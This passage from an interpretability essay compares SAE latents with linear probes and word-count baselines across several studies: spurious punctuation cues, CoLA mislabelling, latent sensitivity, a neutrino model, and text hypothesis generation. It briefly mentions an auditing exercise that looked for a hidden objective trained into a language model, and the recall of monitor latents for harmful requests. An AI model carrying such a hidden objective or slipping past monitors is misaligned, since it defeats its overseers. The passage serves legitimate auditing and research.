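| Stop a classifier from using a known cue | Delete the words that reveal the cue, then retrain |

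### Reading a linear probe

People can interpret a linear probe much like a latent. The probe gives every token a score, $w^\top h_t + c$, so a researcher can run the language model on a large body of ordinary text and read the passages that score highest. If the top passages for a spam probe are all about watches, the probe has probably learned to detect watches.

Kantamneni and colleagues studied classifiers on a dataset of texts written by people or by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The classifiers read only the last token, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers also ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the tokens it scored highest were punctuation too. Counting the final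 characters in each class would have revealed the same flaw without a language model.

The latent's automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so anyone who relied on it would have missed the problem. The text on which the latent fired revealed the problem, and a probe can supply the same kind of evidence.

Latents have an advantage over probes when a dataset has several flaws. Suppose a probe adds 3 to the score for a final full stop and 1 for formal vocabulary. Its highest-scoring tokens will nearly all be full stops, whereas a ranked list of latents can show both cues separately. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* warns that reading a probe could miss a cue that is only the second or third most relevant. A researcher could remove the full stops, retrain the probe and read it again, but would have to repeat this for every cue.

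The post also says that latents made the work considerably easier because sites such as Neuronpedia already show the texts that activate them. This is a practical benefit today, but someone could build a similar tool for probes.

### Flaws that latents revealed first

The question-mark latent at Google DeepMind exposed the same kind of flaw, since only the harmless prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. But a bag-of-words classifier that kept punctuation could have given the question mark a large weight, and its weights are easy to read.

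Because the flaw was in the data, the SAE and the final classifier can use different language models. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset with Gemma 2's public SAEs before training a classifier on a larger model that has none. A team could therefore use SAE latents to clean its data and then deploy a linear probe. This benefit is a reason to have an SAE available, but not to deploy an SAE classifier.

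At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues found the academic-formatting latent by reading the texts that activated the latents with the largest weights in their classifier. It fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When they removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic test sets but not on the human-written prompts. Those synthetic test sets probably shared the flaw, so the drop doesn't show that the latent was a legitimate sign of harmlessness. In their adversarial tests, cues found through single raw coordinates had much less effect than academic formatting.

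Single coordinates are a weak baseline, and a better one is the texts that score highest on the whole probe. Bricken and colleagues argue that word counts miss abstract concepts, but they report no test of word counts on this task. Word counts might have done well here because formatting instructions have a distinctive vocabulary.

They also trained small decision trees, which are easier to read than a regression on thousands of latents. The trees on latents beat trees on raw coordinates but did worse than logistic regression. Their simplest example uses only three latents, and a person can follow every decision it makes. The classifier that people could fully understand therefore didn't have the best score, and a report that claims both interpretability and accuracy should show both for the same classifier. A natural baseline for such a tree would be a tree of the same size built on word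 counts.

In all three cases, the researchers found the flaw with latents first. Kantamneni and colleagues already knew what to look for when they read their probe, so their result shows that the probe contained evidence of the flaw, but not that a person would have spotted it. The published cases also don't show how many flaws the latents missed or how many suspicious latents turned out not to indicate a flaw. In a fairer test, researchers would plant known flaws in clean datasets and give separate groups equal time to find them, with each group using either latents, a probe's top texts or word counts. *Takeaways* suggests that SAEs might do better than other methods on a benchmark with many interpretability tasks and little time.

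### Mislabelled sentences

The most favourable result for a single latent comes from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, with an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the sentences it fired on that were labelled as grammatical were actually ungrammatical. Logistic regression on raw activations also exposed this mislabelling.

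To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote. The vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement.

They then trained three classifiers on the original labels: the single latent, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and logistic regression on raw activations. All three were about as accurate as the original labels when measured against the vote. But on the sentences where the vote differed from the labels, the latent did best and logistic regression did considerably worse than either SAE classifier.

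This doesn't mean that the latent's warnings are more reliable, because half of a classifier's disagreements with the labels are label errors whenever it is exactly as accurate as the labels. Suppose 250 of 1,000 sentences are mislabelled and a classifier is 75% accurate overall. If it is right about 60% of the mislabelled sentences, it disagrees with 150 wrong labels. It must then be wrong about 150 of the other 750 sentences, so it also disagrees with 150 correct labels. An equally accurate classifier that is right about only 40% of the mislabelled sentences disagrees with 100 wrong labels and 100 correct ones. The latent would find more errors, but a person checking all its disagreements would reject the same share. Checking the most confident disagreements first should work better, and the researchers' top examples from both methods were mostly real errors.

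The latent may do better on mislabelled sentences because a classifier with one input can hardly learn to copy mistakes in the labels. If so, other very simple classifiers might share the advantage. The missing baselines are therefore a difference-in-means vector and a linear probe with a very strong penalty. The latent might also agree with the vote because both come from language models, which may judge grammar more strictly than people do. Asking native speakers to judge the disputed sentences would help test this.

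### Pruning latents by their descriptions

People could also use descriptions to improve a classifier directly, by removing irrelevant latents. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested this pruning on shifted data, it brought small gains on two of three tasks.

Their paper contradicts itself about the third task, identifying politicians. The main text says AUROC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, but concludes from this that the task needs all eight latents. The appendix says pruning failed on this task, and the caption of the accompanying plot says two datasets improved and one did not. "Increases" is therefore probably a slip for "decreases". If so, the loss almost exactly cancels the combined gain of 0.076 on the other two tasks, and pruning had no average benefit.

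Even the gains may not depend on the descriptions. On the "living room" task, the latent the language model ranked first also had the highest validation AUROC, 1.0 compared with 0.92 for the next best, so someone could have picked it without reading any description. The language model was also told how the test data would differ from the training data, which the validation score doesn't reflect. To show that descriptions help, a study should compare pruning by description with keeping the latents with the best validation scores, and give every method the same information about the shift.

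### Removing a known cue without labels for it

One of the DeepMind researchers argued that a complete and crisp set of concepts should have done better in DeepMind's experiment. Sam Marks disagreed, and thought the failure might be evidence against interpretability in general rather than against SAEs. A DeepMind researcher replied that a score slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts.

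Marks proposes a task in which people know about an unwanted cue but have no labels that isolate it. Suppose a classifier predicts profession from a short biography, and in the training data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. A linear probe can't learn from these labels which difference matters. Someone who can interpret latents could switch off the ones for gender and keep the rest. According to Marks, the only other technique that works under these conditions is a concept bottleneck network, which makes its predictions from a list of named concepts.

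A simpler baseline, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also worked well on the task that Marks and colleagues had used. Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected and is now less confident that the SAE method will work on more complicated cues, but still thinks the argument for the method holds in principle.

Deletion works when a cue is confined to a few words, such as "she" and "her", but would be much harder for a cue such as writing style. If a cue is also spread over many latents, removing a few of them may not help either, as Fomin found with latents that identified the source dataset. An SAE should have the clearest advantage when a cue affects many words but only a few latents, so a good test would use cues of that kind.

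Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. This seems right for professions, since biographies of male nurses are easy to find. Collecting data is harder for Marks's other example, distinguishing a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks the user believes. Labels can't separate the two on questions where both would give the same answer, and people may struggle to find enough questions where the answers differ and they know which is correct.

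Marks also mentions an auditing exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective trained into a language model. Semantic search of the training data was a good baseline there, which Marks takes as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than expected. Marks draws a narrower conclusion when a linear probe reveals a spurious cue. Reading a probe is arguably interpretability too, so that result weakens the case for SAEs but not for studying activations.

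### Readable latents that miss things

A clear description shows what a latent fires on, but not which similar texts it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures these misses by collecting 15 snippets that activate a latent and asking a language model to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets on which it fires.

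Tian and colleagues tested an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new snippets meant to resemble their real examples, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the snippets that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. Real examples got the same rating 83% of the time, so poor imitations can't explain most of the misses. Average sensitivity, the rate at which latents fire on such snippets, was lower in wider SAEs.

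About 6% of the readable latents therefore missed at least half of what they seemed to represent. The true share could be higher or lower, because the filters removed almost 80% of the sampled latents, including those that fire rarely. A monitor that uses a latent described as "harmful requests" needs a recall figure for that latent as well as the description.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, apply stricter checks outside language. Their model estimates the direction of neutrinos from pulses of light in IceCube, a detector in Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the model's 256-number summary of each event. A latent had to pass four checks before they accepted that it represented a property:

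- It had to separate events with and without the property.
- It had to do so again on events that had played no part in choosing it.
- It had to keep working when they compared events matched on five other variables, such as total brightness and number of pulses.
- It had to do better than other latents that fired about as often.

The best latent for bright, clean events had an AUROC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after matching. Without the matched comparison, readers would have had too much confidence in the latent's label.

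A linear probe predicted how far off the model's direction estimate would be with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the checks. The probe had labels and could combine all 256 numbers, so the SAE may not have lost the information. Its reconstructions explained 99.4% of the variance, and the evidence may have been spread over many latents. Someone who inspected latents one at a time could still have concluded that the model had no information about its own errors.

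Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also used PCA as a baseline for discovery. PCA's tenth component combined clean signals and a noisier type in one direction, while the SAE had separate latents for them. The separation helps someone who wants to understand the model, but the latent for the noisier signals passed the checks in only one of four training runs.

Some of the readable latents had almost no effect on the model's output. Switching off the one for bright, clean events increased the direction error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for unrelated latents that fired about as often. Switching off a latent that had failed the checks increased it by as much as 15 degrees. People could therefore understand a latent perfectly and still learn little about how the model estimates direction. The latent for bright, clean events did affect a second output module that the researchers trained to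 predict the size of the error, so a latent's importance depends on the task.

### Generating hypotheses about text

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that most negative results for SAEs come from tasks where people already know the concept they want to detect or change. They think SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, such as when an editor wants to learn what makes people click on headlines.

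In an earlier study, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts, and selected the latents that best predicted the outcome. A language model then described each selected latent by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it. The result is a hypothesis such as "headlines that mention protests get more clicks".

The baselines were selecting coordinates of the embeddings without an SAE, prompting a language model, topic models, and counts of short phrases. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful. The first baseline is especially informative because it removes only the SAE from the method. The comparison did not include training a linear probe on the embeddings and reading the texts with the highest scores. Movva co-wrote both papers,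 so tests by other groups would be valuable.

Peng and colleagues point out that a latent's errors do less damage when it is used to suggest a hypothesis than when it is used in a classifier. Once there is a hypothesis, people or a language model can label the texts for the concept directly to test whether it predicts clicks. If the latent missed half of the headlines about protests, the new labels would correct for that.

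If 10,000 latents unrelated to clicks were each tested at the 5% level, about 500 would pass by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore generates many hypotheses and evaluates them with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. A latent can also predict an outcome for an uninteresting reason. If a popular website writes more headlines as questions, a question latent will predict clicks even if readers don't care whether a headline is a question. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for variables such as the website when selecting latents.

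The advantage over older methods also depends on the kind of text. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topic models from SAE latents and finds them comparable with its baselines on standard benchmarks but significantly better on abstract and short texts, according to its automatic judge. A short text has few words to count, so an SAE that draws on a language model's knowledge could plausibly help more there.

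For other patterns, counting may be enough. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to find differences between language models. It reports, for example, that GPT-OSS-120B puts information in tables far more often than a Qwen model, and that Grok-4 asks users for more details far more often than GPT-5. Comparing how often each character occurs would probably reveal the first difference, because the tables contain vertical bars. The second is harder to find by counting, because a request for details can be worded in many ways.
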